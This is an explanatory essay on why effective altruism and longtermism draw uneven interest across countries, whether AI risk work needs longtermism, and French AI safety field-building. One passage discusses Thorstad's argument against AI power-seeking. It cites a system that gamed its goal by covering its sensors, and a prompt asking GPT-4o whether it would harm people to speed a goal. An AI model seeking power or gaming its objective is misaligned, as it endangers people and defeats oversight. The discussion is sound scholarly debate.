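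A team ran ten surveys to find out what attracts people to effective altruism and identified two traits. "Expansive altruism" is a willingness to spend time or money on others, even if they are far away. People who score high on it agree, for example, that they would make significant sacrifices for people they will never meet. "Effectiveness-focus" is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even when that feels uncomfortable. People who score high on it agree that it can be right not to help one person in order to help more people. This trait differs from instrumental harm because it doesn't require harming anyone.

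The researchers measured both traits on a scale from 1 to 7 in American adults recruited online, undergraduates recruited through New York University's business school, and effective altruists recruited through social media.

| Group | People | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus | Scored 5 or more on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 259 to 534, depending on the measure | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% |
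| New York students | 96 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% |

Among the American adults, the correlation between expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus was only 0.23, so many people had one trait without the other. After the adults read a short summary of effective altruism, their agreement with it correlated more strongly with effectiveness-focus (0.49) than with expansive altruism (0.32). Their interest in learning more correlated more strongly with expansive altruism (0.47) than with effectiveness-focus (0.21).

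The low percentages in the last column are a reason to doubt that effective altruism fails abroad because foreigners think differently. Most Americans don't think like effective altruists either. If only one student in ten is enthusiastic, an organiser in São Paulo or Nairobi may be getting much the same response as an organiser in New York.

These surveys also offer some support for the explanation from moral psychology. Americans who were more willing to push the man off the footbridge tended to score higher on effectiveness-focus (a correlation of 0.31). If the same is true elsewhere, countries where more people reject the sacrifice might have somewhat fewer potential effective altruists, but the effect would probably be small. If footbridge answers are related to agreement with effective altruism only through effectiveness-focus, the correlation between them would be about 0.15 (0.31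 × 0.49), which accounts for roughly 2 per cent of the variation. The adults and students were all recruited in the United States, so the surveys don't show whether the two traits predict interest in effective altruism in Lagos or Shanghai.

In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) asked whether people need to be unusually good at reasoning to give impartially. They compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists reported giving away about 16 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10 per cent and the general public 4 per cent. Effective altruists generally did better on tests of reasoning, while organ donors showed more empathy. But people with more of either ability tended to help more impartially and effectively,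 and those with both were often the most willing to help this way.

This suggests that someone who finds the longtermist arithmetic cold might still care a great deal about strangers and could respond to an appeal to empathy. But Law and colleagues measured abilities and generosity at the same time, so they can't say whether one caused the other. They all work at American universities and compared types of altruist, not countries.

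### From a national average to one researcher

The explanation from moral psychology fits parts of East Asia best. People in China and Japan seem less ready than Americans to say they would sacrifice one person to save five, and this may go with slightly less interest in choosing the most effective way to help. The explanation does not account well for objections from Latin America or continental Europe, because in Awad and colleagues' data the countries outside Asia clustered together as more willing to make the sacrifice. None of the researchers who compared countries asked people to assess an argument for effective altruism or longtermism.

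Even where national averages differ, they are a bad guide to individuals. If we picked one German and one Chinese participant at random from the Moral Machine survey, the national figures for the switch dilemma imply that they would give the same answer about 55 per cent of the time. In about one pair in ten, the Chinese participant would flip the switch and the German would refuse. In the footbridge dilemma, the Chinese participant would be willing to act and the German would not in about one pair in six. A funder who assumed that a Chinese applicant must dislike utilitarian reasoning would often be wrong and could reasonably offend the applicant.

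AI researchers are also unusual in any country, because they have spent years in technical education, they usually read English, and many have studied or worked abroad. Technical education alone may make a difference. Among 134 American graduates in the surveys about effective altruism, those with STEM degrees were somewhat more interested in reading a book about it and more likely to consider giving away a tenth of their income. They did not score higher on either of the two traits, so something else about them may have made the ideas appealing.

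Researchers in different countries may still reason differently, though. Awad and colleagues' participants were visitors to a website about self-driving cars, and they were younger, more educated and more often male than the general public, so they are probably somewhat closer to AI researchers than the public is. The gap between German and Chinese participants on the switch dilemma was still 24 percentage points.

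## Do people in different countries care equally about future generations?

Longtermists need people to care about those who do not exist yet. Psychologists measure this concern with different questions from those they use to measure willingness to sacrifice one person to save five. In the few poorer countries where they have asked people directly, respondents seem to care about future generations at least as much as people in rich countries do. But the other things longtermists want are much less popular.

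### Measuring concern for people who do not exist yet

The simplest way to measure concern for future generations is to ask people whether they agree with a single statement. Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, have asked whether people agree that "we need to reform to benefit future generations" even if it means some sacrifices now. Results depend heavily on the method. According to *Responsibility to future generations*, the share of Europeans expressing this kind of concern ranged from 25 to 79 per cent in surveys from 1988 and 2008. In one survey, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations, and in another, people chose from a checklist.

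A longer questionnaire, the Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Inventory, draws on longtermist philosophy. People rate seven statements from 0 to 100, for example that it is important to reduce the risk of extinction so that future generations survive. They rate each statement four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Scores usually fall as the dates get more distant. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) cites estimates that only 3 to 20 per cent of Americans care equally about all future generations, however distant.

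People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so researchers also ask them to make trade-offs. Participants may have to divide 100 "moral concern points" among their family, strangers, nature and future generations, or decide how much real money to give away.

Another approach is to ask how many generations ahead people should consider. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, took this idea from the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Indigenous nations in North America whose members traditionally consider how a decision will affect the seventh generation, about 200 years ahead. People can therefore look well beyond their grandchildren without being influenced by Oxford philosophers, though longtermists look thousands of times further.

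In surveys of 1,000 American adults described by The Conversation (2026), respondents cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much other Americans did. If Brazilians make the same mistake, an organiser in São Paulo could overestimate how resistant students are.

### Do poorer people care less?

The largest study seems at first to show that people in poor countries care less about future generations. In *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues collected data on 144 countries and compared a United Nations poverty index with two national scores out of 100. The first, Long Term Orientation, is available for 108 countries and reflects how far a society's values and education prepare it for the future. The second, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, is available for 122 and combines nine environmental, economic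 and social indicators.

The poverty index ran from 0 to about 0.6. For every extra 0.1 on it, a country scored about 6 points lower on long-term orientation and 7 points lower on solidarity. Poverty accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in long-term orientation and 35 per cent in solidarity. More unequal countries also scored lower on both. These links remained after the researchers controlled for democracy, GDP and population.

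But the solidarity index partly measures what a country has achieved, and a government with little money can do less for future generations, however much its citizens care. The index also includes income inequality, so part of its link with inequality comes from how the index is calculated.

Poor people could care more about future generations than rich people do, even if a perfect measure showed less concern in poor countries. Suppose nine tenths of people in a poor country are poor, and 60 per cent of them care about future generations, compared with 40 per cent of the rich. In a rich country, one tenth of people are poor, and 90 per cent of them care, compared with 70 per cent of the rich. The national averages are then 58 per cent in the poor country and 72 per cent in the rich one, although poor people care more than rich people in both. Inferring individuals' attitudes from national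 averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

Law and colleagues warn against this fallacy, so they also analysed individual answers to the Eurobarometer statement, collected from 123,502 people in 34 European countries and regions between 2009 and 2011. Respondents also placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. Each step up was associated with 0.047 points more agreement on a four-point scale, or about 0.4 points from the bottom of the ladder to the top. The link was stronger in more equal countries. Nationality is a poor guide to a European's answer, since only 7 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries.

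Many European governments were cutting spending in those years. People near the bottom of the social ladder may have suspected that they would be the ones making the sacrifices, which would give them a reason to disagree with the statement even if they cared a great deal about future people.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,264 Americans. They randomly gave each participant points worth $5, $10 or $20 and let them keep the points or give any share to charities that protect future generations. Some participants also learned that others had received different amounts. Ten people, drawn at random, received the money they had kept. People with more points gave more, but the share they gave was almost identical at all three amounts. Knowing about the unequal amounts made no clear difference either.

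Participants with higher real-life social standing gave slightly more, about 2 percentage points more of the money for each step up the social ladder. Agreement with longtermist ethics predicted the share given about twice as strongly as social standing did (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and 0.11). Social standing, agreement with longtermist ethics and the amount received together accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation.

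A person who feels poor may need a $10 bonus more than someone who doesn't. Law and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the present can be a sensible response to scarcity, and that thinking less about the future might instead be what makes people poorer. None of the individuals they studied lived in Africa, Asia or Latin America. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* covers individuals worldwide, and reports that richer people were more inclined to return a favour in 69 of 76 countries. But someone who returns favours may not care about people living in the year 3000.

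### A broken bottle on a forest path

Law, Young and Syropoulos ran three experiments, with 8,775 participants in total, to test whether a short appeal could make people care more about future generations. In the main exercise, people imagined dropping a water bottle on a forest path, where it shattered, and then hearing a child coming. They said whether they would pick up the shards and explained why. They then read that it makes no difference whether the child cuts herself in a week, a decade or a century, because "harm is harm, whenever it occurs".

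Next they read three longtermist principles: future people's lives have as much value as ours, an untold number of people will live after us, and we have a responsibility to protect them. Finally they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do to help. The exercise comes from MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which had impressed Mubarak in Nigeria. In another version, participants imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. A control group answered the questions without doing either exercise.

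Both exercises increased concern for future people, but the effects were small. In the first American experiment, participants could give as much concern as they liked to everyone, and concern for future people rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the second, they had to divide 100 points, and it rose by 0.16 standard deviations with the bottle exercise and 0.22 with the committee exercise. More people seem to have dropped out of the committee exercise than the others, so its results may partly reflect who was willing to finish.

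The researchers then repeated the bottle exercise with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The average score on the longtermist questionnaire rose by 6 points, from about 70 out of 100. The number of points people gave to future generations rose from about 10 to 11, or 0.11 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had imagined the bottle and one who hadn't, the first would have given more to future generations only about 53 per cent of the time. The extra point came from the share for family, friends and acquaintances, which fell by almost two points, while the share for strangers stayed practically the same.

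This is one of the few direct tests of a longtermist appeal in middle-income countries, and on average the appeal attracted people slightly. The effect on the questionnaire was similar across countries, although the result for Argentina, which had only 521 participants, fell just short of statistical significance. The effect on the 100 points was statistically significant in three of the five countries. Participants answered immediately after reading what the right answer was, so some may have been trying to please the researchers, and the study does not show whether the effect lasted.

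In the control group, which saw no appeal, people in the Philippines and Argentina expressed more concern for future generations than people in Australia and the United Kingdom. Law and colleagues suggest that more collectivist cultures may emphasise obligations across generations. However, they recruited people in Argentina, the Philippines and South Africa through one online company and people in Australia and the United Kingdom through another, so the gap may partly reflect who signs up for each. The survey was also in English everywhere, and statistical checks gave only partial support for comparing questionnaire scores across countries. These results are weak evidence that Filipinos care more than Britons, but they make it hard to believe that Filipinos care much less.

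### Twelve duties to the future

People who care about future generations may still disagree about what we owe them. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 3,619 people in seven countries rated twelve principles from 0 to 6. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 in each country's official language or languages.

In six of the seven countries, people gave their highest rating to keeping nature and society clean for those who come later. In the seventh, the United States, people rated avoiding harm to future people slightly higher. The principle that humanity and civilisation should not cease to exist because of our actions, which is closest to the longtermists' conclusion, came third overall, while the one closest to their reasoning, that we should maximise the total well-being of present and future generations,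 came tenth.

For another survey question, respondents imagined that their government wanted to ban an advanced technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, that would benefit people now but harm people in the future. They ticked every reason for the ban that they found persuasive.

| Country | Rating: humanity's survival | Rating: greatest total well-being | Persuaded by avoiding harm | Persuaded by survival | Persuaded by total well-being |
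|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.65 | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| France | 5.01 | 4.66 | 31% | 32% | 17% |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.19 | 36% | 32% | 12% |
| China | 5.21 | 4.86 | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| India | 5.13 | 5.17 | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.25 | 5.17 | 39% | 33% | 26% |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.07 | 39% | 34% | 28% |

In every country, fewer people found total well-being persuasive than survival or avoiding harm. The gap was widest in Japan, where three times as many people chose avoiding harm as total well-being. In India it was fairly small, and Indians rated maximising well-being slightly above survival. Total future well-being therefore seems a worse opening argument in Japan than in India, though avoiding harm would be a better one in both.

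Respondents in India and South Africa rated all twelve principles higher than Americans did, so the ratings are not evidence that people in poorer countries dislike talk of future generations. In India 5 per cent of respondents found none of the reasons for the ban persuasive, compared with 11 per cent in South Africa and 17 per cent in the United States. But people in some countries may choose high ratings more readily, and the overall averages for the highest- and lowest-rated principles were only half a point apart. More than 80 per cent of the Indian and Chinese respondents had a degree, and most lived in cities, so they are a poor sample of their countries but a somewhat better guide to the views of AI researchers.

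Hiromitsu and colleagues also report that many of the people who found no reason persuasive had approved of the principles themselves. In written answers about climate change, this group mentioned taxes far more often than other respondents did. *How much do we value future generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations, and many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living for their sake, yet many did not support reducing global warming or the national debt. The paper attributed much of this apparent indifference to distrust of institutions. An organiser who hears a student object to spending money on AI safety could wrongly conclude that the student doesn't care about future people.

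### Descendants or trillions?

A mother in Recife can support a ban on a dangerous technology for her great-grandchildren's sake and still think that the next $4,000 should go to saving a child from malaria. A longtermist who wants to change her mind about the money has to persuade her to add up the interests of people over millions of years and base her choice on the total.

Even after the appeal, participants in the five countries gave future generations only about 11 of the 100 points. Someone who weighed every person equally, and expected 100 trillion future people, would give everyone alive today less than a hundredth of a point combined. The comparison is rough, because the points measure concern rather than donations, and longtermists presumably feel special concern for their families too. But Britons and Australians also fell far short of this standard, so the shortfall is not particular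 to poor countries.

Other evidence also distinguishes concern for future generations from how people rank them against those alive today. *Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present* reports that, in a representative sample of 1,100 Americans, people with more concern for future generations tended to include them more fully in their moral circle. The link was significantly weaker when more concern for the future meant less for the present. In the poverty study, Law and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged helping the future at the present's expense particularly harshly, even when it would do more good.

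They conclude that strong longtermists may be putting people off by framing present and future needs as competing, and suggest that reducing poverty could free people to care about the future. The evidence for this suggestion is mostly correlational, and even if it is right, donors would still have to choose between funding bednets and AI research.

The words "future generations" are therefore probably not what repels people in poorer countries. The ranking better explains the aversion that Araujo described among organisers, and it fits the objections of Batungwanayo and Martin, the South African students. The case is not conclusive, because the surveys in poorer countries did not ask people to choose between malaria nets and the far future, and the evidence on such choices comes mainly from Americans. If this explanation is right, organisers cannot solve the problem just by leaving the ranking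 out of their talks, because students can still see which projects get the grants.

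## Can a researcher accept AI risk and reject longtermism?

A researcher who rejects the view that future generations outweigh people alive today can still think AI is dangerous enough to work on, because it could kill people alive today. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion of them, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. About 170,000 people die each day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so 80 million is more than fifteen months of deaths from all causes.

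That figure measures the danger, but a donor or a student choosing a career also needs to know how much of that danger they can remove. The table below uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of AI safety work removes 1 per cent of the risk. For comparison, bednets save a life for about $4,000.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people alive now | Cost per life saved, counting only them | Cost per life saved, counting 10¹⁴ future people |
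|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | $250 | $0.02 |
| 1% | 80 million | $1,250 | $0.10 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $12,500 | $1 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $125,000 | $10 |

On these assumptions, AI safety saves lives more cheaply than bednets, even without counting future people, if the risk is above roughly 0.3 per cent. AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is well above that, although it also covers outcomes short of extinction. The 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill use is below it. The share of the risk that money can remove matters just as much. If $1 billion removed only a twentieth as much, saving a life would cost $5,000 even at a 5 per cent risk, which is more than it costs with bednets.

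Bednets are an unusually tough comparison, however. A government considering AI safety funding is seldom choosing between that and malaria prevention abroad. American regulators routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved, and by that standard even the bottom row is cheap.

### A duty that needs no arithmetic

People who distrust all such calculations can reach a similar conclusion from the principle that it is wrong to expose others to a grave risk of death without their consent. A driver who races through a village at night does wrong even if the car hits nobody, and nobody needs to estimate the expected deaths to see that. A company that builds a system with a real chance of killing everyone imposes the same kind of risk on eight billion people.

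The people exposed to AI risk cannot each sign a consent form, so in practice consent would have to come through parliaments and treaties. PauseAI, a campaign group with a Dutch founder and a presence in more than 15 countries, complains that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence "without democratic buy-in". It wants a binding treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. When it asks effective altruists for money, it also argues that its work has a high expected value, so a group can appeal to both democratic consent and expected value.

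The duty not to impose risk on others falls on the people who create the risk. It can justify safety tests, licences, a moratorium or an engineer's refusal to take part. It gives a malaria researcher in Nairobi no reason to change fields, because she is not imposing the risk on anyone. It also needs a threshold for acceptable risk, since every driver and every new vaccine exposes somebody to some risk.

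Ordinary safety engineering offers some help with the threshold. The philosopher Huw Price, who has held posts in Cambridge and Bonn, wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already work this way, accepting many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse.

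Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and a 5 per cent risk is 500,000 times higher than that.

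Price rightly calls the aviation figure "very crude". It is a rate per flight, and airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so it is unclear how to apply it to a technology that people might launch once. But the gap is so large that a much laxer standard would lead to the same conclusion. Price also considers the objection that anyone could block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, and that in general one has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. This answer would not satisfy someone who rejects the experts' numbers.

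Price formerly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His essay takes no position on longtermism. It mentions eight billion people and "the future of the biosphere", but its argument doesn't require an estimate of how many people might live later.

### When counting the living is a reason to hurry

Bostrom considers what people would lose if nobody built superintelligence, which neither argument so far does. He deliberately counts only people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence would produce medicine good enough to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the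 medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's more realistic models, safety research reduces the danger during a delay, but people keep dying of other causes. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the danger starts very high and safety research is slow. Valuing later years of life less tends to lengthen the best delay. The answer can be very different when future people also count. Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

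Bostrom does not present the 2026 result as his considered view. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Even so, the Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström was 58 at the time and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

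Bostrom's result depends heavily on AI's medical benefits, so someone who doubts that AI will lengthen or improve life very much should accept very little risk. The result is also an average, and a child has far more to lose than a 90-year-old. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, but patients normally choose surgery for themselves. Someone who believes people must consent to such a risk could oppose the launch even if the odds were good.

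Safety research that causes no delay is a good idea whether or not one accepts longtermism, since it lowers the risk to people alive today whenever the launch comes. But a researcher who rejects longtermism loses one of the best reasons for a very long pause.

### Is longtermism a crux?

Effective altruists call a belief a crux if changing your mind about it would change your conclusion. In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023) argued that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a crux for working on existential risk. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community. She first wrote the post as a memo for a retreat in July 2022, and presented its argument as her own hypothesis, not the foundation's position.

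Many of Zabel's colleagues started with effective altruism, then accepted arguments about the far future, and then turned to AI. She asks what they would do if they woke up without their memories and heard for the first time that existential risks might be imminent. She doubts they would try to interest other people by first teaching them moral philosophy. She thinks they would more naturally say that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people is being reckless with technology. She suspects that the longtermist approach puts off people who find it "too utilitarian or philosophical", but she reports only hints of this.

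She also gives reasons to doubt her proposal. The best counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had joined because of the danger alone. She also accepts that people who agree about the danger might later want different things. If the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter enormously, effective altruists might prioritize it over keeping AI under control, while someone who simply wanted humanity to survive would not.

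Other people in the movement agree with her main point. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people can treat at least some existential risks as a top priority without accepting longtermism. In a comment on her post, Jaime Sevilla went further, saying that even the term "existential risk" carries unnecessary baggage. He pointed to work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes and so avoid contested assumptions about the distant future.

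The most forceful reply came that November from Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. He agreed that nobody wants a global catastrophe, but listed what people lose sight of when they stop thinking as longtermists. One is the difference between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people, after which humanity recovers, and one that kills everyone, which longtermists consider vastly worse. Another is the quality of the future, since humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what it might have.

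Barnes also suspected that for people alive today, preventing catastrophes is probably less cost-effective than helping people or animals directly, though he admitted he had not done the calculations. The table above suggests he would be right about bednets if the risk were 0.1 per cent and wrong if it were 1 per cent. Ian David Moss replied that his organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, had done rough calculations and found preventing catastrophes hard to beat even when counting only the next ten years. Those calculations left out animals. Moss thinks global health has its reputation partly because charity evaluators look for causes with very good evidence, and that many other causes become competitive once a donor accepts wide uncertainty.

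That condition is awkward for anyone who rejects both longtermism and speculative probabilities. They can still argue that companies have a duty not to gamble with other people's lives, but they have no obvious way to show that AI safety does more good per dollar than malaria nets. A commenter in *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* says that people clearly don't need longtermism to support work on global catastrophes, but that it is important when a funder such as Open Philanthropy has to rank that work against other causes.

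A researcher who cares mainly about people alive today might also choose different projects. A forum user called Arepo complained that people who say "you might die" often work only on disasters that could kill everyone, and show little interest in a nuclear war that kills 90 per cent. Another user, titotal, thought lesser catastrophes might be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction, because even a very deadly virus would probably miss people in bunkers and remote villages. A third user replied that the few survivors might never recover, which would make such a virus an existential catastrophe. Even a convinced longtermist would need to know some epidemiology and history to judge that question.

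### Which part do they reject?

Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety, answered both Zabel and Barnes. She called reducing existential risk from AI her "life mission", then added: "I'm not a longtermist and not sure I'm even an 'effective altruist'." She objects to the ethics, because she sees utilitarianism as at best a useful tool for some collective decisions and cares far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers. She wants to prevent an AI catastrophe because it would kill her, her children and everyone she knows. She would also mind if humanity had no future, "regardless of the number of people in it", a view close to Hans Jonas's.

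Vanessa's case shows that a researcher can accept AI risk and reject longtermism, but not that this is common. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch also say they take the danger seriously without relying on longtermist calculations, as do Abungu and colleagues in Africa and the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing red lines.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working in the field when they first posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021 (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), she at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and he at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They object that few people share these beliefs, but do not claim to have refuted them.

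Cremer and Kemp (2024), in the book version of *Democratising Risk*, point out that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers both nuclear extinction and a billion years of sustainable, fair life without major technological progress. They therefore want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from what kind of future would be best. People can agree that extinction is bad but disagree about why. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, objects to the suffering and psychological trauma it would cause, not to the loss of billions of people who would otherwise have been born.

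A longtermist could reply that most fields contain hardly any longtermists, so having many in one small field does little harm. That is less reassuring when the field advises governments. The transhumanist part may also repel people. A reader of *long termism vs existential risk*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, warned that many Christians, Muslims and conservatives would not think a post-human future is worth saving. This is one person's guess, but it would matter in Brazil or Nigeria if it were right.

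Cremer and Kemp also object to the method. They share the worry about fanaticism and suggest that researchers ask whether a danger is plausible enough to deserve attention before multiplying tiny probabilities by vast payoffs.

They are less convinced than Price that AI belongs at the top of the list, and call the story of how it would cause extinction "far from complete". Yet they favour more restraint. They ask why the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recommended research on safe artificial general intelligence instead of delaying or stopping its development, and they cite a 1976 treaty on weather modification as evidence that governments can halt a dangerous technology. They suspect that techno-utopian hopes explain the reluctance to stop. Bostrom's 2026 paper complicates that explanation, because his case for hurrying rests on counting only people alive today, although he too has high hopes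 for the technology.

Cremer described writing the paper as emotionally draining. She and Kemp had shown it to about twenty reviewers, choosing roughly half because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether those fears were warranted. Other effective altruists had disagreed respectfully and improved the paper, and MacAskill responded by offering to help fund in-depth criticism. Cremer also said that she and Kemp agreed with parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. Her account is one side of a dispute in two English universities, but a researcher in Warsaw who depends on the same funders might reasonably hesitate to publish similar criticism after reading it.

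Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who taught at Mainz, speaks much more kindly of effective altruism. In a 2022 podcast interview, Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development*, he says he gives away 10 per cent of his gross income, and the host introduces him as a co-founder of the German Effective Altruism Foundation. The first effective altruists he met impressed him deeply with their "honest desire for ethical integrity". But he sometimes feels that the longtermist scene is "a new branch of the entertainment industry". He complains that most of its authors publish on private blogs without peer review, that it includes almost no women, and that people are drawn to thrilling subjects such as space colonisation.

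These are objections to a community and its standards of evidence. Metzinger does not say in the interview that future people matter less. The AI risk he worries about most is that somebody will create machines that can suffer and then copy them in enormous numbers. He wants a moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because nobody yet knows whether such machines are possible. He starts from a wish to minimise suffering, as did the German-speaking effective altruists who worried about s-risks.

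Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, also describes colleagues there who would not discuss the subject at all. He says several professors of AI said they would refuse to sign the group's document if it even mentioned superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, which they considered science fiction and associated with Oxford and California. He blames industry lobbyists, who feared that a frightened public would not buy their products, but he also thinks his colleagues had understandable reasons, since AI systems often failed at the time. This is one member's recollection of events before ChatGPT, but it suggests that some European experts had dismissed the danger itself, and their reported objections did not concern the value of future people.

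David Thorstad, who has also criticised longtermism, makes a much more careful argument against the danger in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, but argues that it does not follow that the system will seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He acknowledges that some systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that put a bucket over its head so that it would see no unwatered tomatoes, but he thinks such failures are far too small to show that advanced AI would sacrifice humanity.

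Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. What a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave. But anyone who expects AI to seize power needs to answer his main point, that an agent will not always take a useful means to its goal. Bristow and colleagues suggest that one root difference between people who focus on present harms and people who focus on alignment is how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. A researcher who puts that probability close to zero has little reason to work on the problem, even if the argument for doing so doesn't depend on the far future.

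## Does dropping the effective-altruist label bring in more researchers?

Organisers in France have taught AI safety for several years without calling it effective altruism, and they have published unusually detailed results. Students and young researchers founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit, in January 2022 to direct scientific research at the century's most pressing problems, and chose to focus on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. They dropped the effective-altruist name but kept some of the ideas, such as comparing problems by urgency and wanting a desirable future "for generations to come". FTX collapsed ten months later, so they did not drop the name to escape that scandal.

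In a June 2023 report on their first year, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet say they wanted academic approval. AI ethics already had it in France, so professors could easily teach the subject and find support for their research. EffiSciences hoped to win the same approval for the most scientifically grounded work on AI safety, so that students would not have to choose between AI safety and a university career. Dana and colleagues do not say that they were avoiding the effective-altruist name.

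Organisers had reasons to avoid the effective-altruist label. The person who ran the effective altruism club at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris in 2022–23 wrote that organisers sensed more "hostility by default" in France, Italy and Spain, where "utilitarianism" has negative connotations. The club stopped talking about donations altogether, but some students still thought its members were weird people who gave money to the poor in Africa.

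### What EffiSciences achieved

EffiSciences reached about 700 students in its first year or so. The table shows its own figures for four activities.

| Activity | Students | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Two ten-day bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Three accredited university courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved |
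| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact |

EffiSciences ran all of these under the same name, yet 44 per cent of bootcamp participants became highly involved, compared with 2 per cent of hackathon participants. So the type of activity and who signed up for it mattered a great deal. The bootcamps took people who were already motivated and initially gave them about seven hours of technical training a day. The university courses recruited few people, partly because many of the best students wanted internships in France and could not find any in AI safety. Dana and colleagues still valued the courses because they gave EffiSciences credibility with three leading institutions.

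ENS allows a rough comparison between the two names. The effective altruism club had about ten members, and four or five came to a typical session. After one session that nobody attended, the organiser emailed all 300 people on the mailing list individually, and eight came to the next. EffiSciences' Friday meetings on AI safety at the same school grew from a couple of people to about 15 a week within two months. But those meetings began in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, and EffiSciences could invite people it had already trained.

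The effective-altruist name did not put off the school's administrators. The club's organiser spoke openly about effective altruism to the careers office, which was looking for someone to advise students on high-impact work. The school hired the organiser to teach a seminar and advise students.

### The same people under a new name

In spring 2024 EffiSciences set up a separate centre in Paris, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, or French Center for AI Safety). Ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CeSIA reported that it had eight employees and taught accredited courses at two ENS schools. Organisers had repeated its bootcamp more than ten times in Europe and elsewhere, including once in Brazil, and the EU's Erasmus+ programme had paid for some of these. A YouTube video made with its advice drew three million views in a month.

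CeSIA's staff also changed how they present AI risks. They generally show demonstrated failures, and they avoid theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. They still talk about extinction, and have published an article on what kind of "warning shot" might help prevent it.

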